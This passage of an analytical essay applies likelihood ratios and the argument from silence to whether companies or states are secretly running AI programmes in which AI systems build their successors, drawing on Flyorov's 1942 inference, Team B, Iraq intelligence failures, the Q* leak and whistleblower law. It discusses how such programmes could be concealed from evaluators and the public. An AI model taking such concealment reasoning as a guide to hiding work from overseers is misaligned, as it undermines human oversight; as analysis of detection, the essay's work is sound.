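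### A likelihood ratio for unexplained spending

Suppose an analyst adds up a country's or company's spending on AI and can't explain a few billion dollars of it. If there were a sizeable secret programme, a gap like this would be perhaps 99% likely. But it would be perhaps 90% likely even without one, because idle chips, confidential leases, wrong price estimates and ordinary classified work all leave similar gaps. These percentages are judgements, and they give a likelihood ratio of 1.1, which would raise a 10% starting probability of such a programme to about 11%.

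Finding the same gap in chips and electricity as in spending would add little evidence of a secret programme. Any undisclosed data centre needs money, chips and power, whether it serves a secret programme or a bank that keeps its sites private. The three gaps are therefore largely one piece of evidence, and multiplying a separate likelihood ratio for each would count it three times.

A more specific anomaly could justify a ratio of 2 or 3. It would have to be clearly larger than the measurement error, like the missing chips at Megaspeed, and an investigator would first have to rule out resale, idle capacity and ordinary customers. An example might be a large cluster that an intelligence agency had paid for and that had far more power than its known work required.

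Even then, the strength of the evidence depends on how many sites the investigator searched. If 1% of the world's estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts looked this strange for innocent reasons, a search of them all would find about 3 to 13 suspicious sites even if no secret programme existed.

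## What can researchers' silence, moves and hints reveal?

Counts of chips and money are too imprecise to reveal most hidden projects, but researchers can also reveal one when they stop publishing, change jobs or talk. The best-known success with this kind of evidence came in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched foreign journals for work on nuclear fission. He found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published anything on it for two years, according to the Linda Hall Library, a science library in Missouri. He concluded that all three countries were working on an atomic bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge him to build one. He was right about Britain and the United States, though his inference was weaker than the story suggests.

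### How physicists stopped publishing on fission

The silence was the physicists' own idea. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* traces it to Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who had worried about nuclear chain reactions since the early 1930s. When Szilard heard in January 1939 that uranium could split, he urged Enrico Fermi at Columbia University to keep further work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!"

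That spring Szilard and several friends proposed a pact. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Copies would go only to cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark. The American groups they approached and two prominent British physicists agreed. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. Its members doubted that everyone would comply, feared losing credit and funding to rivals who published, and wrongly believed that an American press release had already given away the main result. In April they published an estimate that each fission released three or four neutrons, which made a chain reaction look possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

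After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain withheld papers on fission and on anything else of even remote military interest. Americans kept publishing until June 1940, when two physicists at Berkeley reported the first step towards making plutonium and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. That month Gregory Breit, who chaired a subcommittee of the National Research Council, asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before publishing them, and within weeks his group was holding back every sensitive one.

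The censorship hid important results, including the finding by Fermi and a colleague that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists later measured the absorption wrongly, gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, which they never had enough of.

### What Flyorov could infer

The silence began before the American bomb programme did. In the spring of 1940 the government's uranium committee was almost inactive, and an admiral who attended one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves. President Roosevelt did not approve a serious look at a bomb until October 1941. Anyone who had reached Flyorov's conclusion about the United States in the summer of 1940 would have been wrong.

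Flyorov was largely wrong about Germany. The historian David Holloway says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* that Germany essentially decided during the war not to build a bomb, and he cites an estimate that its whole project involved about 1,000 people. Three countries had stopped publishing, but only two were seriously trying to build the weapon. The missing papers were good evidence that foreign physicists thought fission had military importance, but much weaker evidence of how far any government had got.

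The censorship itself was also public. TIME reported that two American scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" of all the country's scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one. A reader who knew this would have expected some papers on fission to disappear even without a bomb project.

Flyorov's other clue was that no American responded after the *Physical Review* published his and Konstantin Petrzhak's discovery in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously. Igor Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet project's leader, later recalled that this lack of response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb, according to the science bookseller Ptak, who quotes him. But scientists often ignore important papers for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

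Soviet intelligence already had much better evidence. In October 1941 the British spy John Cairncross passed on a secret British report which concluded that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb. Moscow did nothing with it for months. On 28 September 1942 Stalin ordered a project to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible, by Holloway's account after further intelligence, including some about German work. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw Flyorov's letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. A Wilson Center summary credits both Soviet scientists and intelligence reports with prompting the programme, so the letter may have helped, but the missing papers alone probably did not persuade anyone in power.

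### Would the same method work for AI?

Flyorov's method worked partly because nuclear physics was a small field. In early 1939 only two groups in the world, in Paris and at Columbia, were doing the crucial neutron experiment. Even at the end of 1945, the Soviet Union had only about 140 physicists working on nuclear problems, according to Chernyshev (2025). One person could read nearly everything that mattered and notice what was missing. By contrast, NeurIPS, one of several large AI conferences, received more than 20,000 submissions in 2025. A team of ten could stop publishing without visibly changing that total.

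The American papers on fission also stopped within a few weeks, and well-known authors such as Fermi stopped at the same time. AI companies have become secretive over several years, and it is harder to tell who works on what. The paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 had 31 authors. Google's first paper on its Gemini models, in 2023, listed more than a thousand, so a few names missing from the next one would mean little.

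The most important difference is that AI companies have a commercial reason for secrecy, whereas physicists in 1940 had no product to protect. Joliot's team expected publication to help it raise money for nuclear power, but an AI company that publishes a better training method gives it to its competitors. It also doesn't need a pact like Szilard's, because it can forbid its own staff to publish.

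### How AI companies came to publish less

The GPT-3 paper gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters, and described its design, its training data and the computing power used to train it. In March 2023 OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave none of these details, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Google made a similar change at about the same time. Its 2022 paper on PaLM gave the model's size, 540 billion parameters, but the PaLM 2 report a year later omitted it. In May 2023 the Washington Post reported that Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, had told staff that the company would share papers only after turning the research into products.

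The Financial Times, citing interviews with current and former researchers, reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One employee also described resistance to publishing results that made Gemini look worse than its rivals. Under such an embargo, outsiders should expect no paper for at least six months after even an ordinary discovery.

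A broader measure shows the same trend. Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the researchers also changed some of the criteria and the set of companies.

Some developers still publish a lot. DeepSeek described how it trained its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, and the journal *Nature* published a version that September. If DeepSeek suddenly stopped publishing, that would be more surprising than another quiet year at OpenAI, but it might mean only that DeepSeek had decided to protect its products, as its American competitors did.

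### When silence is evidence

Nearly every leading American company now withholds its training methods, so one more company doing so is very weak evidence of a secret programme. Suppose, for illustration, that a company with a secret programme has a 95% chance of withholding its methods and a company without one has a 90% chance. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, which would raise a 10% probability of a secret programme only to 10.5%.

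A sudden stop by one team is better evidence. Suppose a company has a group working on AI systems that design experiments. The group has published every few months for years, then stops while the rest of the company keeps publishing. If a secret programme had absorbed the group, the chance of such a stop might be 40%. If there were no programme, it might be 10%, because groups also break up, move to product work or face a new publication rule. The likelihood ratio is then 4, which raises the probability of a secret programme from 10% to about 31%.

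As with odd-looking data centres, this evidence is much weaker if the observer searched widely to find it. Say the company has 20 research groups and each has a 10% chance of going quiet in a given year for innocent reasons. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 88%

If a secret programme had absorbed one of the groups, giving it a 40% chance of going quiet, the figure would be

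1 − (0.6 × 0.9<sup>19</sup>) ≈ 92%

Finding one silent group after searching the whole company therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.05. Flyorov avoided this problem because he was a fission expert looking for fission papers, and had not searched all of physics for a gap.

How much a silence reveals also depends on its subject. A company has commercial reasons to hide a cheaper way to train models. It has less reason to stop reporting the share of its research done by AI, if it has published that figure regularly and the figure attracts investors. If OpenAI or Anthropic dropped such a measure without explanation while still publishing others, a secret programme and embarrassment at a disappointing result would both be more plausible explanations than they are for missing training details.

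### Job moves and quiet start-ups

Soviet intelligence also followed individual scientists. Wilson Center's *Yellow Notebook No.1 Translated*, a set of notes on Soviet intelligence files, records a December 1941 message from London. It reported that the American scientists Harold Urey and George Pegram had visited Britain in November in connection with uranium-235, the isotope used in the Hiroshima bomb. Cairncross, a well-placed spy, could not find out the purpose of the visit. Moscow knew who had travelled, when and on what subject, but could not tell from the journey what the two governments were planning.

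Researchers' disappearance from public view can be a sign of a secret programme. Yulii Khariton published work on nuclear chain reactions before the German invasion, then ran the Soviet nuclear weapons laboratory from 1946. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that he did not think Khariton's role became known until the 1980s.

Disappearances are hard to interpret in AI because so many are innocent. In a field of 30,000 people, if 1% drop out of view each year because they fall ill, retire, join a trading firm or stop posting online, 300 people disappear annually, as many as a fairly large secret laboratory might employ. Among 140 physicists, the same rate would produce one or two disappearances a year, so a sudden loss of ten would stand out.

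Ilya Sutskever's case shows how easily people can misread an absence. He was OpenAI's chief scientist when he helped remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and he largely disappeared from public view after Altman returned a few days later. "What did Ilya see?" became a popular joke, and some people seriously suspected he had seen a frightening breakthrough. In sworn testimony in October 2025, he described a 52-page memo he had written for the board, in which he accused Altman of lying to colleagues and setting them against one another. This bitter dispute explains his absence as well as a secret discovery would.

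Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and a month later announced Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that said it would release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. By April 2025 it had reportedly raised $3 billion with only about 20 employees. It was open about its existence and purpose but disclosed almost nothing about its progress, so it was a better candidate for hidden research than most companies. But at the costs Epoch AI uses, $3 billion would buy about 94,000 H100-equivalents, including the data centres to house them. That is about a twentieth of what OpenAI probably had at the end of 2025, and the start-up also had to pay its staff. Sutskever's reputation and the company's silence are evidence of its ambition, which investors already knew about.

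DeepSeek's R1 model surprised investors in January 2025, although the company had published detailed papers for about a year before that. Most people outside the field had not been paying attention. Watching quiet start-ups would not have helped anyone anticipate DeepSeek.

Moves into government are just as ambiguous. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels, including OpenAI's chief product officer and Meta's chief technology officer. The army announced the appointments publicly and described the work as advice, so they are weak evidence of preparation for a secret joint project. A stronger sign would be several specialists in training large models leaving the same team within weeks, without naming a new employer, and moving near the same secure site. Each detail has innocent explanations, but few of them would account for all the details.

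### The Q* leak

The crisis at OpenAI in November 2023 also produced the most famous leak about AI progress. Reuters reported that, before Altman's removal, several researchers had written to the board about a discovery they said could threaten humanity. The project was called Q* (pronounced "Q star"). Given enough computing power, its model could reportedly solve certain mathematical problems at primary school level, which made some researchers very optimistic about the project's future.

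Reuters had two anonymous sources for the letter but had not seen it, and could not verify what Q* could do. Another anonymous source soon told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in Altman's removal. Altman called Q* an "unfortunate leak", which suggests the project was real. In March 2024 a law firm that OpenAI had hired to review the affair found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal.

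In July 2024 Reuters reported that Q* had become a project called Strawberry that aimed to improve models' reasoning. That September OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to work through a problem in many steps before answering. On a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, o1 solved 83% of the problems, compared with 13% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. Other companies soon built reasoning models of their own.

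The leak therefore concerned a real and important advance, though some people dismissed it as a machine that did primary school arithmetic. OpenAI was not hiding a superhuman system, as others believed. One of Reuters' sources compared Strawberry to a published method in which a model learns from its own successful reasoning. This is self-improvement in a loose sense, but people designed the method and ran the training. OpenAI released o1 about ten months after the leak, close to the upper end of Daniel Kokotajlo's guess that the public learns of a new capability three to nine months late. Q* is an example of ordinary company secrecy, but an outsider in November 2023 could not have told it apart from something larger.

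### What makes a warning credible

Moscow doubted its spies in 1941 because their information seemed too good. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, had to consider who would gain if he believed the reports of Western atomic research, and he suspected a trick to make the Soviet Union waste money on a dead end. The reports were true, but Cook recounts in *Radioactive Leak* that even after Stalin had ordered work to begin, Beria threatened to send the project's scientists "into the cellars" if the material turned out to be false.

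The same question arises with AI, because companies gain from sounding impressive and many employees own shares. Insiders can also be sincere and mistaken. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine publicly claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and lost his job over it. The risk he took was evidence that he believed the claim, but most experts who read his published conversations with the chatbot were not convinced.

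People inside a secret project may also misunderstand it. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet bomb programme, could not tell most of his scientists that some of his ideas came from spies abroad. Many of them saw answers whose source they could not see and wrongly concluded that another Soviet group was working on the same problems. An employee at an AI company who sees unexplained results from another department could make a similar mistake.

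Technical detail convinced Kurchatov himself. When he read the stolen British report in late 1942, he could compare it with what Soviet physicists knew, and concluded that very good physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than he had thought. A leak about recursive self-improvement would be similarly persuasive if it included internal records that outside experts could check. Useful records would show which systems proposed the experiments, which steps people still approved, how much computing power the work used, and how the resulting models performed.

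Confirmation from a second, independent source also helps. Two sources whose claims each have a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise a 10% probability to 50% if they learned of the programme separately, but only to about 25% if both were repeating what one colleague told them.

A credible warning must also add something to what the company already admits. After the open statement by 1,224 employees, another anonymous remark that companies could be close to automating AI research would have a likelihood ratio near 1. An employee who produced evidence that nobody at OpenAI still chose research projects would contradict a specific public statement, and checking the records could show who was right.

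### What whistleblowers can safely report

Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and threatened to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. Kokotajlo refused, at the risk of losing about 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists exposed the practice, OpenAI said it would not enforce the agreements or take anyone's vested shares. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, called for a "right to warn" about AI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, and many AI risks were not yet regulated.

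California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly addresses this. It protects frontier developers' employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They are protected if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The protection covers reports to managers, the state's attorney general or federal authorities, but not to journalists. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. An engineer who merely noticed that AI had taken over the company's research might not qualify for protection. The engineer would have a better case if the company had lied to regulators about it, because California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the authorities.

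US securities law also protects employees who tell federal regulators that a company has misled its investors, and they may receive a reward. This could cover false statements about how far a company had automated its research, if the difference mattered to investors. In the European Union, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It can extend to public disclosure when the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent.

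Staff of a classified American programme have fewer options. They can take an urgent concern to an inspector general and, through a set procedure, to the intelligence committees in Congress, but they risk prison if they give classified information to a journalist. Even a well-documented warning about a state programme could therefore reach members of Congress without becoming public.

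## When does finding no evidence count against a programme?

No whistleblower has produced records of a closed loop at an AI company, and no defector has publicly described a government laboratory where AI systems build their successors. People who doubt that such programmes exist often cite this silence. Historians call this kind of reasoning the argument from silence, as when they conclude that something did not happen because no writer of the time mentions it. Its strength depends on how likely a real programme would have been to produce evidence that reached the public.

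### The steps of the argument

Applied to a secret programme, the argument runs as follows:

1. If the programme existed, somebody able to reveal it would probably have noticed it.
2. That person would probably have recorded it or told someone.
3. The record or report would probably have reached the public.
4. No such report has reached the public.
5. So the programme probably does not exist.

The first three steps follow the philosopher Timothy McGrew, who in 2014 proposed asking whether a historical author would have noticed an event, whether the author would have written it down, and whether the text would have survived. Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence* applies this method to early Christianity and shows how quickly the argument weakens, because the three probabilities have to be multiplied. If each is 90%, a real event has a 73% chance of leaving a record that we know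 about. If we thought the event was as likely as not, silence then raises the probability that it never happened from 50% to 79%. If each is 67%, the chance of a record is only 30%, and silence raises the 50% to less than 60%.

The argument is weaker still when the silence is second-hand. Milstead's example is the Victorian critic Walter Cassels, who argued that the second-century bishop Papias did not know the Gospels of Luke and John. Papias's own work is lost, so Cassels relied on the historian Eusebius, who wrote about two centuries later and did not report that Papias had mentioned them. For such a mention to reach us, Papias and Eusebius both had to notice the fact and record it, and both records had to survive, which makes six probabilities instead of three. If each is 60%, silence raises the probability that Papias did not know these Gospels from 50% to only about 51%.

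Public reports of a state programme often depend on a foreign intelligence service discovering it, and then on a journalist hearing about the discovery, confirming it and publishing it. There can therefore be no public reports for years after the discovery, as happened with Biopreparat.

However, multiplying the steps gives the chance of exposure by only one route. Suppose insiders have a 30% chance of exposing a programme, satellites 20% and company accounts 10%, all independently. The chance that at least one of them does so is

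1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 50%

Nobody can measure such probabilities precisely. The philosopher John Lange, whom Milstead discusses, thought that historians would have to keep relying on hunches because many historical events are unique. Milstead suggests trying the highest and lowest values that seem reasonable and checking whether the conclusion changes.

### The likelihood ratio of silence

Let *D* be the detection probability, the chance that evidence would have become public by now if the programme existed. Let *F* be the false alarm rate, the chance that apparent evidence would have appeared by now although no programme exists. The probability of silence is then 1 − *D* with a programme and 1 − *F* without one, so

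likelihood ratio of silence = (1 − *D*) / (1 − *F*)

If 100 of 1,000 situations contain a programme and *D* is 80%, 20 of the 100 programmes produce no evidence. If *F* is 10%, 810 of the 900 situations without a programme also produce no evidence. A programme therefore exists in 20 of the 830 situations with no evidence, or about 2.4%. The table repeats the calculation for lower detection probabilities and shows the results when evidence does appear.

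| Detection probability | Likelihood ratio of silence | Estimate after silence | Estimate after evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.22 | 2.4% | 47% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 5.8% | 36% |
| 20% | 0.89 | 9.0% | 18% |
| 10% | 1 | 10% | 10% |

A state programme that began two or three years ago belongs near the bottom of the table. At the discovery rates that past cases suggest, it would have had a 10% to 39% chance of being discovered by now. Someone who initially put the probability of such a programme at 10% would therefore still put it between 7% and 10% after finding no evidence.

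The last two columns are connected. In a passage on Econlib, Eliezer Yudkowsky explains that the starting probability is a weighted mix of the estimate after evidence and the estimate after silence, so it must lie between them. In the first row, evidence appears in 17% of situations and silence in 83%, and

(17% × 47%) + (83% × 2.4%) ≈ 10%

Finding a given kind of evidence can raise the estimated probability that a programme exists only if not finding it would lower that probability. For example, someone who dismisses a lack of suspicious spending because a competent programme would leave no trace in the accounts cannot later treat suspicious spending as strong support.

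But the two effects can differ in size, because some evidence is rare but decisive. In *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), the philosopher Elliott Sober considers fossils of animals intermediate between two species. Finding one can be good evidence that the species share an ancestor, but failing to find one is only very weak evidence against it, since few animals become fossils. Internal records from a whistleblower may be similar. Suppose a secret programme has a 5% chance of producing such a leak, and convincing records have a 0.05% chance of appearing if there is no programme. A leak would raise a 10% estimate that the programme exists to about 92%, while the lack of one would lower it only to 9.6%.

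Sober also discusses a fishing net with holes so large that small fish always escape. However many times the net comes up without small fish, that is no evidence that the lake has none. Satellite surveys of data centres have the same limitation. They are fairly good evidence that a country has few unknown sites above 10 megawatts, but no evidence about a server with eight chips.

Anyone using the formula must also decide what counts as silence. There are always rumours about AI companies, and some data centres always look odd, so silence hardly ever occurs if a rumour is enough to count as evidence. If only records checked by outside experts count, false alarms become very rare, but many real programmes would also produce no such records. Whoever makes the argument should set the standard before looking, because otherwise it is easy to hold welcome rumours to a lower standard than unwelcome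 ones.

How much a refusal to answer a question reveals depends on who refuses. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* proposes that a source often stays silent because what it wants people to believe conflicts with outside limits on what it can say. For example, a listed company wants to reassure its investors but faces penalties for lying to them. If it had repeatedly said that people choose its research projects and then declined to repeat this when asked, the refusal would be informative. An intelligence agency that declines to comment on every question would give the same answer with or without a programme, so its refusal has a likelihood ratio of 1.

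### Team B and the missing Soviet system

In 1976 the director of the CIA, acting for a presidential advisory board, had a group of outsiders, which became known as Team B, re-examine the evidence behind the official American estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. Its members acknowledged in their declassified report, CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), that the organisers had deliberately picked people with a gloomier view of the Soviet threat than most intelligence analysts held. They had at most twelve weeks.

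One chapter covered American missile submarines, which were safe only while the Soviet navy could not find them in the open ocean. Every official estimate since 1971 had concluded that it would remain unable to, and the most recent gave it little chance of success in the next ten years. Team B pointed out that the Soviet Union had been investing heavily since the mid-1960s in ways to detect submarines without relying on sound. After so much effort, Team B wrote, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand". It suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed some systems, and would deploy more within a few years.

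The heavy investment was a reason to think a working system was more likely, but the failure to see one was not. The obvious alternative explanation was that the research had not yet worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the research had a 30% chance of producing a deployed system by 1976, and that American intelligence had a 50% chance of noticing such a system. If it noticed nothing, analysts should have lowered their estimate to about 18%. If it had no chance of noticing, the estimate should have stayed at 30%. Analysts should have raised the estimate only if they had reason to think that apparent evidence was less likely to turn up if the Soviet Union had a system than if it had none.

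Team B had better arguments than this one. Its members wrote that American agencies understood the technology poorly, that the US Navy tightly controlled much of the relevant intelligence, and that nobody could forecast Soviet success without a thorough review. They objected to an official estimate that, as they read it, put the chance of success at zero. The Soviet research they worried about also existed, and Hackaday's *Hide Silent, Hide Deep* (2020) describes work on magnetic detection, on the noise of a submarine's wake, and on radar that could pick up slight disturbances of the water above it. These were reasons to give the missing evidence little weight, which would have left the estimated chance of Soviet success unchanged.

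The group still has admirers. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits it with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet Union, partly by exposing "mirror-imaging", the habit of assuming that an adversary thinks as one's own side does. An agency that looks mainly for the methods its own country would choose is less likely to notice others, and may not realise that it is missing them.

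Missing evidence can sometimes point towards a secret programme, as the missing papers on nuclear fission did for Georgy Flyorov. He had good reason to expect those papers if nobody was keeping secrets. But if the Soviet research had failed, nobody would have expected to see the evidence that Team B was missing.

### Iraq's two opposite errors

Intelligence agencies first gave too much weight to a lack of evidence about Iraq's weapons programmes, and then too little. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they missed Iraq's main effort to enrich uranium. In *Spies, Lies, and Weapons*, Pollack recalls that when he was a young CIA analyst, the agency's technical experts thought Saddam Hussein was much further from a nuclear weapon than inspectors later found. In April 1991, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency's nuclear division still told a congressional committee that American knowledge of the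 programme was "good at the strategic level", according to the Wilson Center's *Proliferation Watch* (2013). Inspectors uncovered the enrichment effort within months.

The agencies learned from this that Iraq could hide a large programme. According to an essay on E-International Relations, analysts in later years knew they were not seeing a full weapons programme, but could easily explain this by Iraq's history of deception. When Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil defected in 1995 and said that Iraq had destroyed its weapons, the analysts kept their earlier view. In October 2002 the American agencies concluded in a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion in March 2003, investigators found neither weapons stockpiles nor an active nuclear programme.

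Iraq's obstruction of inspectors was a large part of the case that it had hidden weapons. The intelligence scholar James Wirtz told Defense Media Network that analysts could see Saddam doing himself serious political harm by impeding the inspectors, and believed no rational leader would do so with nothing to hide. The obstruction was evidence, because a government with hidden weapons is more likely to obstruct inspectors than one without. But the analysts did not look hard enough for other explanations, such as the possibility that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons.

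### The aluminium tubes

The most famous evidence was Iraq's secret attempt to import aluminium tubes. *Iraq WMD assessments, pre-July 2002*, a section of the British Chilcot inquiry's report, reports that the seizure of some tubes in Jordan in 2001 did not deter Iraq. By that November, intelligence indicated that Iraq wanted 100,000 of them.

Some American analysts thought the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in 2001 that Iraq could use them for rockets, but found their specifications "consistent with earlier Iraqi gas centrifuge rotor designs". The CIA's weapons centre also favoured the nuclear explanation. The Energy Department's enrichment experts considered the tubes better suited to conventional rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. The specifications matched an Iraqi rocket programme, and the tubes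 would have been inefficient in a centrifuge. The Wilson Center notes that the two departments were right. Despite the disagreement, Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, told the public that the tubes were "only really suited for a nuclear weapons program".

Calling evidence "consistent with" a programme addresses only the top half of a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the programme exists. Iraq's tubes could fit a centrifuge programme and still be poor evidence of one if they fitted a rocket programme better. The secrecy of the purchases didn't settle the matter, because Iraq was under sanctions and had reason to hide imports of rocket parts too. The Energy Department's experts could judge how well the tubes fitted each explanation because they knew what a good centrifuge tube looks like.

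In Britain, a committee under Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, investigated what had gone wrong. Its *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Butler, Chilcot and colleagues, 2004) compared the government's assessments with the underlying intelligence, including reports that officials had rejected. The committee found that Britain's internal assessment of the tubes had been careful, but that the dossier the government published in September 2002 did not mention that the tubes would need substantial re-engineering to work in a centrifuge. The committee concluded that this omission had the effect of "materially strengthening the impression" of a nuclear purpose, as quoted in The Independent.

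PBS (2004) reported that the committee criticised the dossier more generally for giving readers the impression that the intelligence was "fuller and firmer" than it was. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee also criticised an over-reliance on questionable human sources. It linked the two errors about Iraq, finding that after underestimating the country once, analysts had tended to overreact and lean towards the worst case.

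### What the inspectors did not find

Jervis (2010), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, agrees that analysts were far too certain and neglected the significance of missing evidence. But he thinks better analysis would have made the estimate less certain, not fundamentally different. He says the evidence was good enough to win a civil case against Saddam but not a criminal one. Even the State Department's intelligence bureau had said only that the evidence did not establish that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, not that Iraq wasn't rebuilding it. Nobody, including opponents of the war and analysts in the Arab world, had offered an explanation of Saddam's behaviour close to the one historians now accept.

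The absence of evidence should have counted for more after United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002. They found no weapons of mass destruction and nothing at a site supposedly central to the biological programme, and they found aluminium tubes being used as parts of artillery rockets. Yet neither the American nor the British agencies reassessed their conclusions, and Butler's committee called their lack of interest "odd". Analysts may have thought that the inspectors had gone to the wrong places. The inspectors had time to follow up only about half of the British leads.

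Even a half-finished search that found nothing should have lowered confidence that Iraq had active programmes. Suppose an analyst was initially 80% sure that they existed, and thought inspectors had a 50% chance of finding them if they did and almost no chance of reporting them by mistake if they did not. If the inspectors found nothing, the odds would halve from 4:1 to 2:1, and the probability would fall to 67%. A second round of equally good inspections at other sites that also found nothing would lower it to 50%, and a third to 33%. After the first round, active programmes would still have been more likely than not, which agrees with Jervis's view, but the result would have been a good reason to wait for the second round.

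Jervis suspects that analysts stopped examining the evidence closely once they realised that the war would happen anyway. Apart from that, he doubts that political pressure explains the failure, because the intelligence services of countries that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had active programmes. The journalist Thomas Powers disagrees. In a reply in The New York Review of Books, he argues that the estimate was wrong in every particular and gave the White House the case for war it wanted, and he cannot accept that this was an honest mistake. Jervis's comparison with other countries is good evidence that the basic belief was an honest mistake, but it doesn't explain why the American agencies expressed that belief with so much certainty. Jervis accepts that the political atmosphere encouraged that certainty.

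### When concealment is a reasonable explanation

People who run secret programmes hide evidence, so concealment is a possible explanation when investigators find none. In *Of Conspiracy Theories* (1999), the philosopher Brian Keeley pointed out that investigators of a conspiracy, unlike physicists, study people who may be trying to mislead them. He therefore did not think it irrational in itself to explain away contrary evidence. But he objected that as a theory gets older, and more investigations find nothing, its supporters have to suppose that more officials, journalists and experts are lying or deceived. Eventually they distrust so many people and institutions that they have little basis left for believing anything.

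David Coady replied in *Conspiracy Theories and Official Stories* (2003) that official accounts do not always deserve such trust. How much they deserve depends on how independent the institutions behind them are. In a country where the government controls the press, a hundred newspapers that report nothing may be no better evidence than one. M R. X. Dentith, in *The Philosophy of Conspiracy Theories* (2014), argues that we have to judge each theory on its own evidence and can't assume conspiracies are rare without looking at how often they have happened.

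These positions are easier to reconcile when applied to particular programmes. Anyone who believes that Anthropic had already closed the loop by October 2026 must also believe that the company deceived METR's evaluators and that no employee who knew has spoken out. Keeley's objection is strong here. A small classified laboratory would not need such widespread deception, because its staff would only have to keep the secrets they had sworn to keep. For a Chinese laboratory, Coady's point about the press applies as well.

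The same formula can be used when some programmes are assumed to be well hidden. In the example of 1,000 situations with 100 programmes, say 50 of the programmes have such good security that they never produce evidence, while the other 50 each have an 80% chance of producing some. There would then be no evidence in 870 situations, made up of the 50 with well-hidden programmes, 10 with other programmes and 810 with no programme. Finding no evidence would therefore lower the probability of a programme from 10% to 6.9% (60 out of 870). But if a programme did exist, the probability that it was well hidden would rise from one half to five sixths.

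So silence makes it less likely that a programme exists, but more likely that any programme which does exist is well hidden. The first effect is easy to overlook. In this example, the probability of a well-hidden programme does rise slightly, from 5% to 5.7%, because silence is certain with such a programme and only 90% likely without one. Team B's reasoning is right to that extent, but such a small rise cannot make an improbable programme probable.

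Investigators also need to estimate what share of secret programmes would be well hidden before they search, and they need reasons for the estimate other than the search finding nothing. Somebody who expected a leak, heard of none and then decided that the security must be perfect has replaced the original hypothesis with a less probable one. Past cases such as GCHQ's cryptography can give an independent reason to expect good concealment. So can direct signs of concealment, such as the false names that engineers used at China's secret lithography laboratory in Shenzhen. If investigators found AI researchers working under aliases at a guarded site, this would be evidence of a secret programme and would help explain why so little else had come out.

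Some concealment wouldn't help to hide a programme. Anthropic's redactions from METR's report keep details from the public, but METR's evaluators had read the material before Anthropic removed it, so the redactions can't have hidden a closed loop from them.

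## How probable is a secret programme when the indicators are combined?

People who suspect a secret programme usually point to several indicators at once, for example that a company has stopped publishing, that its spending is hard to explain and that its staff have gone quiet. Each may be weak evidence, but together they can add up if they have separate causes.

### Indicators with a common cause

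Suppose the starting probability of a secret programme is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and three indicators each have a likelihood ratio of 2. The indicators are independent if seeing one makes the others no more likely, both when there is a programme and when there isn't. If they are independent, their ratios multiply to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, the odds become 8 to 9, and the probability rises to 47%.

Secrecy about budgets, papers and staff often fails this test. A company worried about competitors may tighten all three in the same month, and a defence ministry may classify all three under one rule. Suppose such a clampdown happens at 60% of companies with a secret programme and 30% of those without one, and that a clampdown always produces all three indicators and nothing else produces any of them. If 100 of 1,000 companies have a programme, 60 of them will have a clampdown, as will 270 of the other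 900. The probability of a programme is therefore 60 in 330, or 18%, whether an observer counts one indicator or all three.

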